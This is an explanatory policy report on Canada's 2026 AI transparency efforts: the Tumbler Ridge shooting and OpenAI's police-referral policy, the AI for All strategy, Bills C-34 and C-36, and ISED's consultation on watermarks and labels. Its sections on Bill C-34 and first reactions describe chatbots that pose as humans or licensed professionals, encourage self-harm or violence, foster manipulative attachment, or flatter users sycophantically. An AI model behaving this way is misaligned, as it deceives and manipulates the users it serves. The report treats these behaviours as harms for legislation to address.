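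After the attack, OpenAI gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) information about the account. The British Columbia government said that OpenAI did not raise its concerns about the attacker at a previously scheduled meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting. OpenAI asked the province for an RCMP contact the following day. The public learned of the ban only when *The Wall Street Journal* reported it on 20 February.

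Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa to discuss their safety practices (Global News, *OpenAI reps summoned to Ottawa to discuss concerns following Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). By 26 February the company had sent him a letter disclosing that the attacker had got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the RCMP released her name. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, also wrote that the company would have informed the police about the account if its new steps had been in place earlier, according to CP24 (2026).

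The steps were better detection of people who evade bans, more attention to the highest-risk users, stronger protocols for contacting police, and a direct point of contact for Canadian law enforcement. But the test for a referral sounded much the same. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) quotes the letter as promising to contact police when conversations cross into "an imminent and credible risk". If the new test would have led OpenAI to call the police when the old one did not, the change must lie mostly in how staff apply those words, which outsiders could not see.

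British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted to take the decision away from the companies. He called for a national standard with clear minimum requirements for reporting, according to RED FM's *The Tumbler Ridge shooter had another Chat GPT account*. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police, Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (DW).

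The case for a reporting duty is that a private company should not decide alone when a threat to the public is serious enough for the police. But the result depends on where Parliament sets the threshold. A law that copied OpenAI's "imminent and credible" test might have changed nothing in this case. A lower threshold would be more likely to catch a future attacker, but it would also send police to the homes of people who were writing fiction, venting or in distress. Companies facing penalties for not reporting would probably report more than the law required, and some users might stop confiding in a chatbot when it could direct them to help.

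A law could instead require companies to publish their safety and escalation policies: what their systems look for, when a person reviews a flagged conversation, and what leads to a call to the police. Regulators and the public could then challenge a threshold before a tragedy, and companies would not have to hand over more private conversations. A general transparency law could address this kind of problem, and Geist later proposed an AI Transparency Act to ISED. Publication alone would leave the final decision with the company, so it would not have guaranteed a call about the Tumbler Ridge account. Neither approach would have stopped the attacker from opening a second account.

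The shooting made it harder to rely on voluntary promises from chatbot companies, and in June the government proposed legal duties for some chatbots in Bill C-34. The shooting also broadened transparency proposals, which had mostly concerned what companies tell their users, to include what companies tell the authorities about those users.

### What parliamentary committees heard

At least six parliamentary committees studied some aspect of AI in the first half of 2026. The House ethics committee was studying the challenges AI poses and how to regulate it. The committee's *Evidence* for 2 February (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, among the witnesses. The Privacy Commissioner also appeared before the committee. The briefing package in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee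 on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2026) included a paper on synthetic media by a forum of Canada's digital regulators.

Solomon appeared three days later with ISED's associate deputy minister, Mark Schaan, and part of the hearing dealt with the government's own transparency. The Conservative MP Michael Barrett said the Canada Revenue Agency had spent $18 million on a chatbot that gave tax filers wrong information 66 percent of the time. He asked Solomon to guarantee that federal AI systems would keep an audit trail. Without one, he said, someone who filed an access-to-information request might get a printed result with no record of how the system had produced it.

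Solomon answered that departments keep all records "of business value" but not transitory ones, and that the Treasury Board has rules on automated decisions and a public register of hundreds of government AI uses. People can use the register to find out that a system exists, but it does not settle Barrett's question, which depends on whether officials treat the prompts and intermediate outputs behind a decision as transitory. Solomon also told the ethics committee that the government was considering transparency in automated decision systems for its coming legislation, as a way to prevent built-in bias.

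In April, the House heritage committee made the most specific recommendation on transparency. It called for mandatory labels on AI-generated content, in a standard form that the public can see and understand, according to CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026). The labels would cover all relevant sectors, including online platforms and broadcasting. This went further than the amended AIDA, which left out online platforms.

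According to CKOM, the heritage committee wanted a framework for labelling content "created with the assistance of artificial intelligence", and suggested metadata and digital watermarks as methods. Read literally, that wording could include an article that a journalist wrote and then ran through a grammar checker. If most professional content carried a label, readers would learn very little from it, so a workable law would have to specify how much AI assistance makes a label necessary.

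Other studies were less far along. The Senate's transport and communications committee was examining AI in its sector (*Evidence*, 15 April 2026), and the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights held a hearing on 20 April on AI's effects on vulnerable groups and the right to work (*Evidence*, 2026). The House industry committee, which had studied AIDA, held the last meeting of its AI inquiry on 16 June and expected to report in the fall (Giuliani, 2026).

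### AI for All

Carney launched the national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The full text is in the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which has six pillars:

1. Protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy, which includes privacy, online safety and AI transparency.
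2. Empowering Canadians through AI training, jobs, and support for culture and languages.
3. Powering shared prosperity by helping businesses and public services adopt AI.
4. Building a sovereign foundation of computing power, data and research talent under Canadian control.
5. Scaling Canadian companies with investment capital and government contracts.
6. Building partnerships with other countries on standards, investment and access to markets.

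The strategy keeps the economic aims of Solomon's first speech but treats protection as a way to achieve them. In 2025 the minister had warned against too much regulation. A year later the government wrote that "trust is not a brake on innovation". It cited a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. It also reported that only 12 percent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services, and it wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034.

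Low trust may not be the main reason businesses don't use AI, though. Among firms that had not adopted it, 78 percent told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit what they sell, and better labels and audits would do little to persuade them. Trust and use are probably more closely linked for consumers and for workers whose employers bring in AI.

In a single sentence, the government promises to "work on AI transparency", including tools such as watermarks, so that people can better understand when they are dealing with AI systems or AI-generated content. "Work on" is weaker than the verbs elsewhere in the same pillar, where the government says it will "introduce" online safety laws and "modernize" consumer privacy legislation. The government could keep the transparency promise by holding a consultation, issuing guidance or passing a law.

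In the text introducing this commitment, the government writes that people and businesses need clear signals to identify AI-generated content and to know when they are engaging with an AI system, as well as monitoring and reporting of incidents and of how systems operate. It also mentions the growing use of AI agents. All five subjects of the July consultation therefore appear in some form in the strategy, but the commitment itself covers only AI-generated content and interaction with AI systems.

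#### CAISI, certification and standards

Three other commitments would produce information about AI without requiring every company to disclose it. The government will invest $50 million to expand CAISI, which it launched in 2024. The institute is to track emerging risks, carry out technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". These evaluations could inform the public better than a company's own account of its model. But no Canadian law requires developers to submit models for testing, so CAISI needs companies' cooperation to learn anything it can't find out from a public version.

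It is also unclear how much of the $50 million is new. Solomon had already told the ethics committee in February that "we have invested $50 million in the AI safety institute". The word "expand" in the strategy suggests additional money, but the government gave no start date or number of years to distinguish the two sums. According to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, the whole strategy includes more than $2 billion of spending and mixes new measures with ones already announced.

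The Canada Trusted AI Certification program is meant to help people identify trustworthy AI products. It follows calls for certification and trust labels in the 2025 consultation. A seal could help shoppers who don't read technical documents, but only if it has a definite meaning. The government did not say who would certify products, what they would test for, whether companies would have to take part, or what would happen when an update changed a certified product.

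Standards could supply some of those answers. The government promised to renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI program, which it expects to support testing and certification against common standards and help Canadian companies sell abroad. It did not explicitly link the program to the new certification, although a seal would be hard to run without an agreed testing method.

The table separates what the government funded or dated in the strategy from what it only said it intended to do.

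| Commitment | Money | Date | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI transparency, including watermarking | None specified | None | Whether to use a law, standards or voluntary measures |
| Expansion of CAISI | $50 million | None | How many years it covers and how much is new |
| Trusted AI Certification | None specified | None | Criteria, certifiers and whether it is voluntary |
| Standards Council AI program | Renewal promised, no amount | None | Size and length of the funding |
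| New privacy and online safety laws | None specified | None | The contents, until the government tabled its bills later in June |

The government did set dates for other parts of the strategy, including 2034 for its business adoption target and 2031 for a new public supercomputer and up to 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption. Some economic programs also had much larger budgets, such as $500 million to expand a regional program for AI adoption and commercialization. Darpan Magazine (2026) described the strategy as "light on timelines and details", which was especially true of the safety and transparency measures.

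#### Still no general AI law

The strategy does not mention a standalone AI law, as CPA Ontario observed. Later in June, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology urged the government to write one. The committee had held six meetings on AI in 2026 and reported that Tumbler Ridge had renewed interest in legislation. Its interim report called for a comprehensive legal framework with testing before deployment, risk-based enforcement, and a regulator independent of government.

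The senators welcomed much of AI for All and the general direction of Bill C-34, but pointed out that the bill would cover chatbots rather than AI in general. They made no separate recommendation on transparency, though they listed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act among the foreign laws Canada could learn from. Their proposal was closer to AIDA than to Solomon's approach, but it addressed one of the main complaints about AIDA by taking the regulator out of the minister's department. Glenda Crisp, who heads the Vector Institute, one of Canada's three national AI institutes, told the committee she would instead begin by updating the privacy laws, as Solomon planned to do.

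Solomon thought the narrower bills were enough to deal with the problems undermining public trust. After tabling the privacy bill on 15 June, he said the legislation before Parliament gave the government the tools it needed (Osman, 2026). Osman added that enforcement of many of the measures was still years away.

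## June 2026: the privacy and online safety bills

Two of the bills Solomon had in mind would create new duties to tell people about AI. Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, covers AI-generated content on social media and the behaviour of some chatbots. Bill C-36, the proposed Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, covers automated decisions about individuals. Neither applies to AI systems in general, so their reach depends on which companies and uses fall within their definitions.

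### Which services Bill C-34 covers

Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. The Government of Canada (2026) argued that existing laws apply once harm has happened, and that very little requires online services to prevent it. Most of the bill concerns children and harmful content. Its best-known measure is a ban on social media accounts for people under 16, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

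*Bill C-34* (Parliament of Canada, 2026) defines a social media service as a website or app whose primary purpose is to let users communicate across provincial or national borders by sharing content. The bill imposes duties only on "regulated" services. A service is regulated if its number of users meets a threshold that Cabinet sets, or if it is smaller but Cabinet designates it because of a significant risk that it carries harmful content. The bill does not specify the threshold. It also exempts private messaging features, so it does not cover a fake video that someone sends to a family group chat.

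To count as a chatbot service, a system must, among other things, be "capable of being used" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user, such as friendship, intimacy or therapeutic support. This is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Because the test is about capability, a general assistant such as ChatGPT would probably qualify even though many people use it only for work, while a retailer's bot that can only track parcels probably would not. A bank's customer-service bot is harder to classify if it runs on a general language model and could keep up a friendly conversation for weeks. Cabinet could settle such cases by exempting systems that exclusively serve a purpose it names in regulations.

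The bill's chatbot duties also apply only if a chatbot meets a user threshold or Cabinet designates it because of a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada. A small companion app could therefore operate without any of these duties until Cabinet designated it.

### Labels on synthetic content

Bill C-34 defines synthetic content as an audio or visual representation of a person, object, place, entity or event that people are likely to mistake for an authentic recording. The definition applies whether or not AI produced the content. A convincing composite made by hand in an editing program would count, while an AI-generated cartoon would not. The definition excludes text, so an AI-written news story or product review would need no label.

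This is much narrower than the House heritage committee's April proposal. The bill focuses on content that might deceive people about what happened, regardless of how much AI was used to make it.

The operator of a regulated social media service would have to take adequate measures to label synthetic content that meets criteria in the regulations, "to the extent that it is reasonable" to do so. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would judge what is adequate and reasonable. It would have to consider how well the measures catch synthetic content, how well they avoid labelling authentic content by mistake, whether identification is technically feasible, and the operator's size and resources. If the Commission ignored mistaken labels, a platform could comply by labelling almost everything.

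The Commission could also require specific labelling measures by regulation. The clause on those measures has no reasonableness limit, so the duty could become much stricter without a new vote in Parliament.

The bill would require platforms to identify synthetic content after it is uploaded, using signals in the file, their own detection software or the uploader's word. The developer of an image generator already knows that its output is synthetic but would have no duty to mark it. ISED acknowledged in its July discussion paper that the obligation would not cover the developers and deployers of generative systems.

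A separate clause on automated accounts would require platforms to label harmful content if they had reasonable grounds to believe that a computer program had made it more prominent by repeatedly posting or spreading it. The clause covers only the bill's categories of harmful content, such as incitement to violence, so it would not apply to a network of bots promoting a false but non-violent rumour about a company.

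The bill would require platforms to block sexual deepfakes. A platform would have 24 hours, unless regulations set another period, to block a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the person did not consent. The same deadline would apply after a user flags such an image, unless the platform dismisses the flag as, for example, frivolous or made in bad faith. If the platform does not act, the user could complain to the Commission, which could order the platform to block the image permanently in Canada.

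### Chatbots that pose as people

The operator of a regulated chatbot would have to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human being in a way likely to mislead a user, or is otherwise deceptive about being an AI system. A company with adequate measures could comply even if its chatbot occasionally claimed to be human, so the requirement is weaker than the prohibition DLA Piper described.

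The clause also does not expressly require a notice at the start of a conversation, which the amended AIDA would generally have required. Bill C-34 covers fewer systems than the amended AIDA and regulates how they behave. An operator might well decide a notice is the easiest safeguard, and the Commission could require one by regulation.

The rule on professionals applies only when a chatbot poses as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and, based on that deception, gives advice that a user could reasonably be expected to rely on. A chatbot that openly identifies itself as AI could still give medical advice, good or bad, without triggering this clause.

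Operators would also have to guard against chatbots that encourage violence or self-harm, and against manipulative techniques that build an emotional attachment and may lead users to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality. The Commission could add other behaviours. The bill lists factors the Commission must weigh for the labelling duty, such as size and technical capacity, but none for the chatbot duty. A small operator would therefore have little idea what counts as adequate from the statute alone.

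### Police referrals and safety plans

Bill C-34 addresses the problem that Tumbler Ridge exposed, but it would not require companies to call the police. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to self-harm, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The Commission would issue guidelines on when operators should notify the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will cause death or serious bodily harm. That wording does not require the danger to be imminent, whereas the policy OpenAI applied to the attacker's account did.

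The guidelines would not be binding. A review of the act would have to recommend whether to make notification mandatory. The review would be due to begin within three years of the review clause taking effect.

Disclosure of the companies' own policies would be compulsory. Each regulated service would file a digital safety plan with the Commission and publish a version of it. The plan would have to include any criteria the company uses to decide whether to notify police, and how many times it did so. A chatbot operator would also have to report:

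- its assessment of the risks of harmful content and harmful behaviour, and how well its safeguards work;
- how many complaints users made through its flagging tool, by type, and what it did about them;
- a summary of the findings of any research it conducted or commissioned on these harms.

The last of these could reveal a lot, since companies often know more about their products' effects than outsiders do. But the public version may leave out trade secrets and confidential technical or commercial information, and it must leave out the circumstances of individual police referrals. Researchers could see more than the public, because the Commission could accredit a university or other research organization and order a company to give that organization's researchers access to specified data for a project on online safety.

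### The Digital Safety Commission

Cabinet would appoint three to five full-time members to the Commission for renewable terms of up to five years and could remove them only for cause. They would be more independent than AIDA's commissioner, who would have worked inside ISED. Cabinet would still decide which services the law covers and when each provision takes effect.

The Commission could compel witnesses and documents, send inspectors into business premises with a warrant or the occupant's consent, and order an operator to change its practices. It could have its orders enforced as orders of the Federal Court. Penalties depend on what the company has done:

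| Conduct | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|
| Breaching a duty, such as the duty to label | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue |
| Defying an order, obstructing the Commission or misleading it, on summary conviction | $15 million or 4% |
| The same offences, on indictment | $20 million or 5% |

The greater amount applies in each case, and every day a breach continues counts as a separate violation. A company that exercised due diligence would have a defence.

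Much of the law would take effect only once regulations were made. Cabinet would set the user thresholds and the exemptions for chatbots. The Commission would write the criteria for synthetic content, any specific labelling measures, and the detailed requirements for safety plans, but would first have to publish drafts and take comments. The labelling duty, for example, applies only to content that "meets the criteria provided for by regulations", so platforms would not have to label anything until the Commission had opened, consulted and finished its rules. To speed up the start, the bill would let the chair exercise all of the Commission's powers alone until at least two other members are in office.

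### Automated decisions under Bill C-36

On 15 June, Solomon introduced Bill C-36, which would replace the privacy rules in PIPEDA with a new statute. *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026), by the law firm Gowling WLG, compares the two bills side by side and sets out the clauses on automated decisions.

Bill C-36 defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, including simple rules-based software as well as machine learning. The bill would clearly apply if a loan officer accepted a scoring program's recommendation to refuse a loan, but it is less clear that Quebec's rule would.

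The lender would have to publish a general, plain-language account of how it uses such systems for predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on people. It would have to explain a particular result only if the applicant asked for an explanation in writing. The lender would have 30 days to reply, or up to 60 in some cases, and could charge no more than a minimal fee. It would have to identify the type of personal information used, where it came from, and the reasons or principal factors behind the result. The applicant could also make written representations to an employee able to review the decision.

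The right would mainly be useful to workers and borrowers who already suspect that software was involved, because a lender would not have to mention the software when it refuses a loan. The company's published account might say that it uses automated systems in lending, but an applicant would have to look for it. In Quebec, the business has to tell the person without being asked.

The right to be heard is also limited, because the clause requires access to an employee who can review the result but does not expressly require that employee to reply or give reasons for upholding it. The duties fall on the organization that uses the system, so if the lender bought its scoring program, it would need a contract requiring the developer to supply enough information to explain a score.

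The threshold for a "similarly significant effect" is unclear. Refusing a mortgage would presumably meet it. Using a customer's browsing history to charge them more might not, at least for small purchases. The Government of Canada (2026) gave inappropriate "surveillance pricing" of this kind as an example of the unfair practices the bill addresses. But the bill's text does not mention it, and Solomon planned to ask the new regulator for guidance, according to The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* (2026).

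### Deletion and deepfakes

Bill C-36 would require an organization to dispose of a person's data on request if it had collected, used or disclosed the data in breach of the act, if the person had withdrawn consent, or if it no longer needed the data to provide a product or service the person had requested. In the second and third cases, it could refuse on several grounds, including an undue adverse effect on the organization that outweighs the effect on the person. "Dispose" includes anonymizing the data, so the organization could keep a version that no longer identifies anyone. The right is therefore more conditional than the guarantee of deletion on request that The Logic (2026) reported.

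The deletion clause does not mention deepfakes, despite Solomon's suggestion in October 2025. It may still cover some. A realistic fake of a named person is arguably personal information, which the bill defines as information about an identifiable individual. If a company made the fake from that person's photographs without valid consent, it would probably have broken the act, and none of the listed grounds for refusing deletion would apply.

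The clause would be much less useful against a private individual who made a fake for amusement or revenge, because the act covers commercial activity. The victim might have a claim against the website hosting the image, but would have to show that one of the conditions for deletion applied to the site. For a sexual deepfake on a large platform, Bill C-34 offers a faster and clearer remedy. For other fakes, such as a video of someone endorsing a fraudulent investment, Bill C-34 might provide only a label.

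### What changed from Bill C-27

Most of the automated-decision rules in Bill C-36 come from the privacy part of the 2022 Bill C-27. Bill C-36 adds the chance to make representations to an employee. It also states that personal information includes information "inferred about the individual". A person who asked a company for their data could therefore expect to see predictions about them, such as an estimate that they will miss a payment, as well as the facts behind those predictions. But Bill C-27 applied to decisions with a "significant impact", and the new comparison with legal effects may exclude some decisions that Bill C-27 would have covered.

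The biggest change is to enforcement. Under Bill C-27, the Privacy Commissioner would have investigated companies, and a new tribunal would have heard appeals and imposed penalties, according to the law firm WeirFoulds. Bill C-36 drops the tribunal and moves oversight of private-sector privacy to the regulator that Bill C-34 would create, which would be renamed the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. A designated Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner would lead this work within the commission. The existing Privacy Commissioner would continue to oversee federal institutions.

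The new body could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious offences, fines could reach $25 million or 5 percent.

The government's case for a single regulator is that problems such as synthetic content and children's safety involve both privacy and online harm. A deepfake victim would not have to work out which of two agencies to approach. But BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"* (2026) pointed out that the government was taking authority from an existing office and giving it to one that did not yet exist. Bill C-36 would also rename the Commission that Bill C-34 creates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), so as drafted it appears to need Bill C-34 to pass.

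Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* observed that Bill C-36 has no counterpart to AIDA. A system that uses no personal information, such as one that writes software or controls a factory, would generally fall outside the bill, however risky it is.

### Three narrower bills

Bill C-16, the Protecting Victims Act, makes it a crime to share non-consensual sexualized deepfakes. Bill C-25, the Strong and Free Elections Act, targets deepfakes in elections. Both bills punish or prohibit harmful uses of AI but do little to inform people about ordinary uses. Bill C-16 had not yet received royal assent when Miller tabled Bill C-34, which includes a clause that applies if C-16 receives it. ISED described Bills C-16 and C-25 as "recently passed" when it opened the July consultation.

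The status of Bill C-8 is less clear. It contains the Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act, which would require designated operators in sectors such as banking, energy and telecommunications to report cyber security incidents to regulators, including those caused by AI. ISED wrote in July that the government had "put in place" these rules, but described what they "would" require, which suggests that the reporting duty had not yet taken effect. The duty would cover an attack on a bank's systems but not, for example, a hiring program that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants.

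Bill C-34, like the privacy bill, went into the summer without a second-reading debate, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-34* (2026).

### First reactions

In an interview for *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit* (Osman, 2026), Solomon said he was "extremely confident" that Bill C-36 and three other bills, on online safety, sexual deepfakes and election deepfakes, would protect children, personal information and privacy. He also said the 2023 voluntary code would stay in place to encourage a culture of responsibility. The code had 46 signatories at the time.

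Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the AI + Society Initiative at the University of Ottawa, saw a good foundation but doubted the government could build on it soon. He told Osman that creating the regulator would take at least 18 months after the online safety bill passed, and that nobody could enforce the rules before then. He also said Ottawa had not explained how it would regulate AI tools themselves. That gap would remain even with a fully staffed Commission, which would have no power over most AI systems.

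Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called Bill C-34 "an important first step if the bill is well put together", according to CKOM. That is a large condition because so many of the bill's duties depend on regulations. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, wanted the government to do more about sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, according to insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). The bill's clause on manipulation would cover flattery that fosters an unhealthy attachment. It might not cover a chatbot that merely tells a user that a bad business plan is brilliant, though the Commission could add such behaviour by regulation.

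The CCLA criticized the privacy bill's broad exceptions and said the bill did not go far enough on documented AI harms, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026).

### What the bills leave uncovered

Solomon's confidence was easier to justify for the aims he named than for AI transparency. The government seems to have recognized this before it tabled either bill, since it had already promised separate work on transparency in its strategy. ISED opened its consultation less than six weeks after Solomon introduced Bill C-36 and asked about the subjects on which the bills are weakest.

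The table shows what the bills would require, and it includes Bill C-8 for incidents. OpenAI, for example, would have a deployer's duties when it runs ChatGPT, but another company building a chatbot on its model would not by itself give OpenAI duties under Bill C-34.

| Subject | Developer | Deployer | Social media platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content | No duty to watermark or otherwise mark output | No duty to label what it publishes | Label realistic synthetic audio and images, where reasonable; block sexual deepfakes (C-34) |
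| Chatbots | No duty unless it also runs the chatbot | For regulated chatbots, reduce the risk of posing as a human or licensed professional (C-34); nothing for other chatbots | No separate duty to disclose that an account is a chatbot |
| Automated decisions | No duty to give deployers the information they need for an explanation | General public account, and an explanation on request (C-36); no notice with each decision | Same as a deployer when it makes such decisions |
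| How systems work | No duty to publish training data, capabilities or test results | Safety plans for regulated chatbots (C-34), limited mainly to online harms | Safety plans, with the same limit (C-34) |
| Serious incidents | No general duty to report | Cyber incidents at designated critical operators (C-8); totals of user complaints for regulated chatbots (C-34) | Totals of harmful content and user complaints (C-34); no general duty to report AI failures |
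| AI agents | Nothing specific | Nothing specific, though the chatbot and automated-decision rules could cover some agents | Nothing specific |

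## July 2026: the consultation opens, with questions on AI-generated content and chatbots

ISED opened the consultation on 23 July 2026 and gave people until 23 September to fill in an anonymous online survey or send comments by email. The government invited anyone living in Canada to take part and said it would welcome views from businesses, researchers, civil society organizations, and First Nations, Inuit and Métis groups.

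The two-month consultation was about twice as long as the 2025 strategy consultation, although much of it fell during the summer holidays. The survey was again anonymous, which made it hard to know whether every answer came from a real person, and ISED said it might again use AI tools to process the feedback. ISED also planned to treat submissions as public documents and told people to leave out confidential information. Public submissions help outsiders check the department's summary, but a company would be less willing to explain in one, for example, how often its watermark fails.

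### What the government had and had not decided

ISED started from the commitment in AI for All to work on transparency, but asked whether further action was needed and, if so, what form it should take. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa wants the public's input on AI transparency rules*, noted that the government was not yet suggesting specific measures and acknowledged that industry might already be solving some of the problems. Respondents could therefore argue for anything from leaving the market alone to passing a new statute.

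The discussion paper covers five topics: AI-generated content, interaction with AI, information about AI systems, serious incidents and AI agents. Under most of them, ISED asked when transparency matters, who should provide it, whether existing practices and laws are enough, and what the government should do if they are not. It also asked questions that apply to all five.

One question was how any measures should account for small and medium-sized businesses. The answer probably depends on the measure. A five-person shop can put a notice at the top of its chat window, but it can't design a watermark. An exemption based only on company size would excuse the shop from the notice as well as the watermark.

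ISED also asked how to keep federal measures consistent with those of the provinces, the territories and other countries. Ontario and Quebec already have disclosure rules, and large AI companies have to meet foreign ones. A federal rule that required a different label or file format would add cost while giving people little extra information.

Finally, the department asked whether action would be premature in some areas, and how to design measures that keep up with the technology. Waiting has drawbacks too, because AI use is growing quickly. ISED cited Statistics Canada data from the second quarter of 2026 in which 19.2 percent of companies reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous year, up from 12.2 percent a year earlier.

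### How watermarks and metadata work

Watermarking is one of the two main ways developers can mark AI-generated content invisibly. A watermark is a signal in the content itself. In an image, for example, the generator changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that detection software can recognize. Google's SynthID can watermark images, audio, video and text.

Provenance metadata is a record stored in an image file without changing the picture. It can include which tool made the image, what edits followed and whether AI was involved. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main specification. Software that follows it adds a cryptographic signature that lets anyone who checks the file later detect tampering with the record or the image.

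Metadata can hold a detailed history, but it is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and some platforms discard it when they compress an upload. A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, but it carries much less information and can be read only with the right detector.

Text is harder to watermark because it has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a set of likely candidates. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a well-known scheme in which software divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step and makes the model more likely to choose green ones. A detector that can reconstruct the lists then counts the green words.

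Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the watermark raises the share of green words in the output to 70 percent. A 200-word passage would then have about 140 green words, compared with about 100 in ordinary writing. Ordinary writing would reach 140 by chance less than once in ten million passages, so a detector could flag the passage with little risk of error. A 20-word product review would have about 14 green words, but roughly 6 percent of ordinary reviews would have at least that many, so flagging such reviews would wrongly label many human-written ones as AI-generated.

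Paraphrasing weakens the signal further, because the replacement words are green only about half the time. The scheme also needs several plausible next words to choose from, and there are few when a model is reciting a quotation or a list of capital cities. ISED described text watermarks as brittle and easy to remove, and reported that many experts consider them too immature for reliable use.

People who intend to deceive can also strip the marks from images, audio and video, or avoid them altogether. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer may be able to switch off watermarking, or can choose a model that never had it. ISED cited the case of an Ottawa couple who lost a significant sum in 2023 after a deepfake video of a well-known person persuaded them to make a fraudulent investment, and the scammers had good reason to use a tool that left no marks.

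In a KPMG survey that ISED cited, nearly three-quarters of large Canadian businesses said AI-powered fraud had cost them between 1 and 5 percent of their annual profits over the previous year. Those are the companies' own estimates, and a company may not know whether a forged invoice came from an AI tool. Marking rules would probably prevent little of this fraud. Marks are more useful when the creator is honest and the content later loses its context, as when people repost an AI-generated picture of a wildfire and assume it is real.

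Marking can also harm honest creators. According to ISED, some critics have warned that systems for tracing the origin of content could also identify who made or published it. A photographer might want the credit, but being identified might put someone who films police misconduct at risk.

### How much AI makes content "AI-generated"

ISED gave four examples that reasonable people might classify differently:

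- a smartphone photo that the phone's AI processes before saving it
- an article that a journalist drafts with AI and then substantially rewrites
- a real photograph that a designer alters with AI-assisted editing tools
- a song with original vocals over an AI-generated backing track

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran into this problem in 2024. It had begun labelling images "Made with AI", partly based on metadata from editing software. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. The metadata could show that someone had used an AI tool, but the label did not distinguish between removing a speck of dust and generating the whole scene. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July and later made the notice less prominent on content only edited with AI. ISED cited the episode as an example of a label too broad to be meaningful.

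The right threshold for labelling depends on the label's purpose. If the purpose is to tell people whenever AI played a part, all four of ISED's examples might need a label. If it is to warn people about content that misrepresents reality, the phone photo and the song usually would not need one, and the designer's photograph would need one only if the change could mislead. Bill C-34 takes the narrower approach for social media.

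A law can also set different thresholds for invisible marks and visible labels. A rule on watermarks can be broad, because a watermark on a harmless image doesn't distract anyone. Visible labels compete for attention, so a rule on them may need to be narrower. The EU has adopted roughly this division.

The choice of threshold also affects who should have the duty. A developer can mark everything its generator makes but doesn't know how people will use it. The person who posts an image knows the context but may lie about it, and the platform often has to guess. ISED left open who should be responsible.

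### Do labels help?

ISED identified two ways labels could backfire. People who see them constantly might stop noticing them, or people might assume that anything without a label is authentic.

*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of the second problem. In a preregistered online survey, more than 1,300 participants in the United States and the EU rated true and false claims that came with either AI-generated or human-made images. Labels on AI-generated images made participants less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones. When labels were in use, participants also found false claims with human-made images more credible.

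Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, although it only described how the picture was made. This could help people who mislead with real photographs, for example by presenting an old picture of a wildfire as today's. The risk would be larger if platforms missed a lot of synthetic content, because convincing fakes would also benefit from having no label.

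Labels may have less effect on text. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted participants' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels did not significantly change that shift, participants' judgments of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it, even though more than 90% of participants who saw a label believed it.

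The labels may still have informed readers. A good argument for paying student athletes is no worse because a machine wrote it, so readers may have had little reason to discount it. But the result suggests that a label alone won't protect people from mass-produced persuasion. Both studies measured reactions in a survey, so neither can show whether people would still notice labels after seeing thousands of them on social media.

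### When people need to know they are dealing with AI

On its second topic, ISED distinguished conversations with AI from cases where AI affects someone who never communicates with it, such as a job applicant. It also raised recommendation algorithms and noted that people disagree about whether scrolling through a feed counts as interacting with AI.

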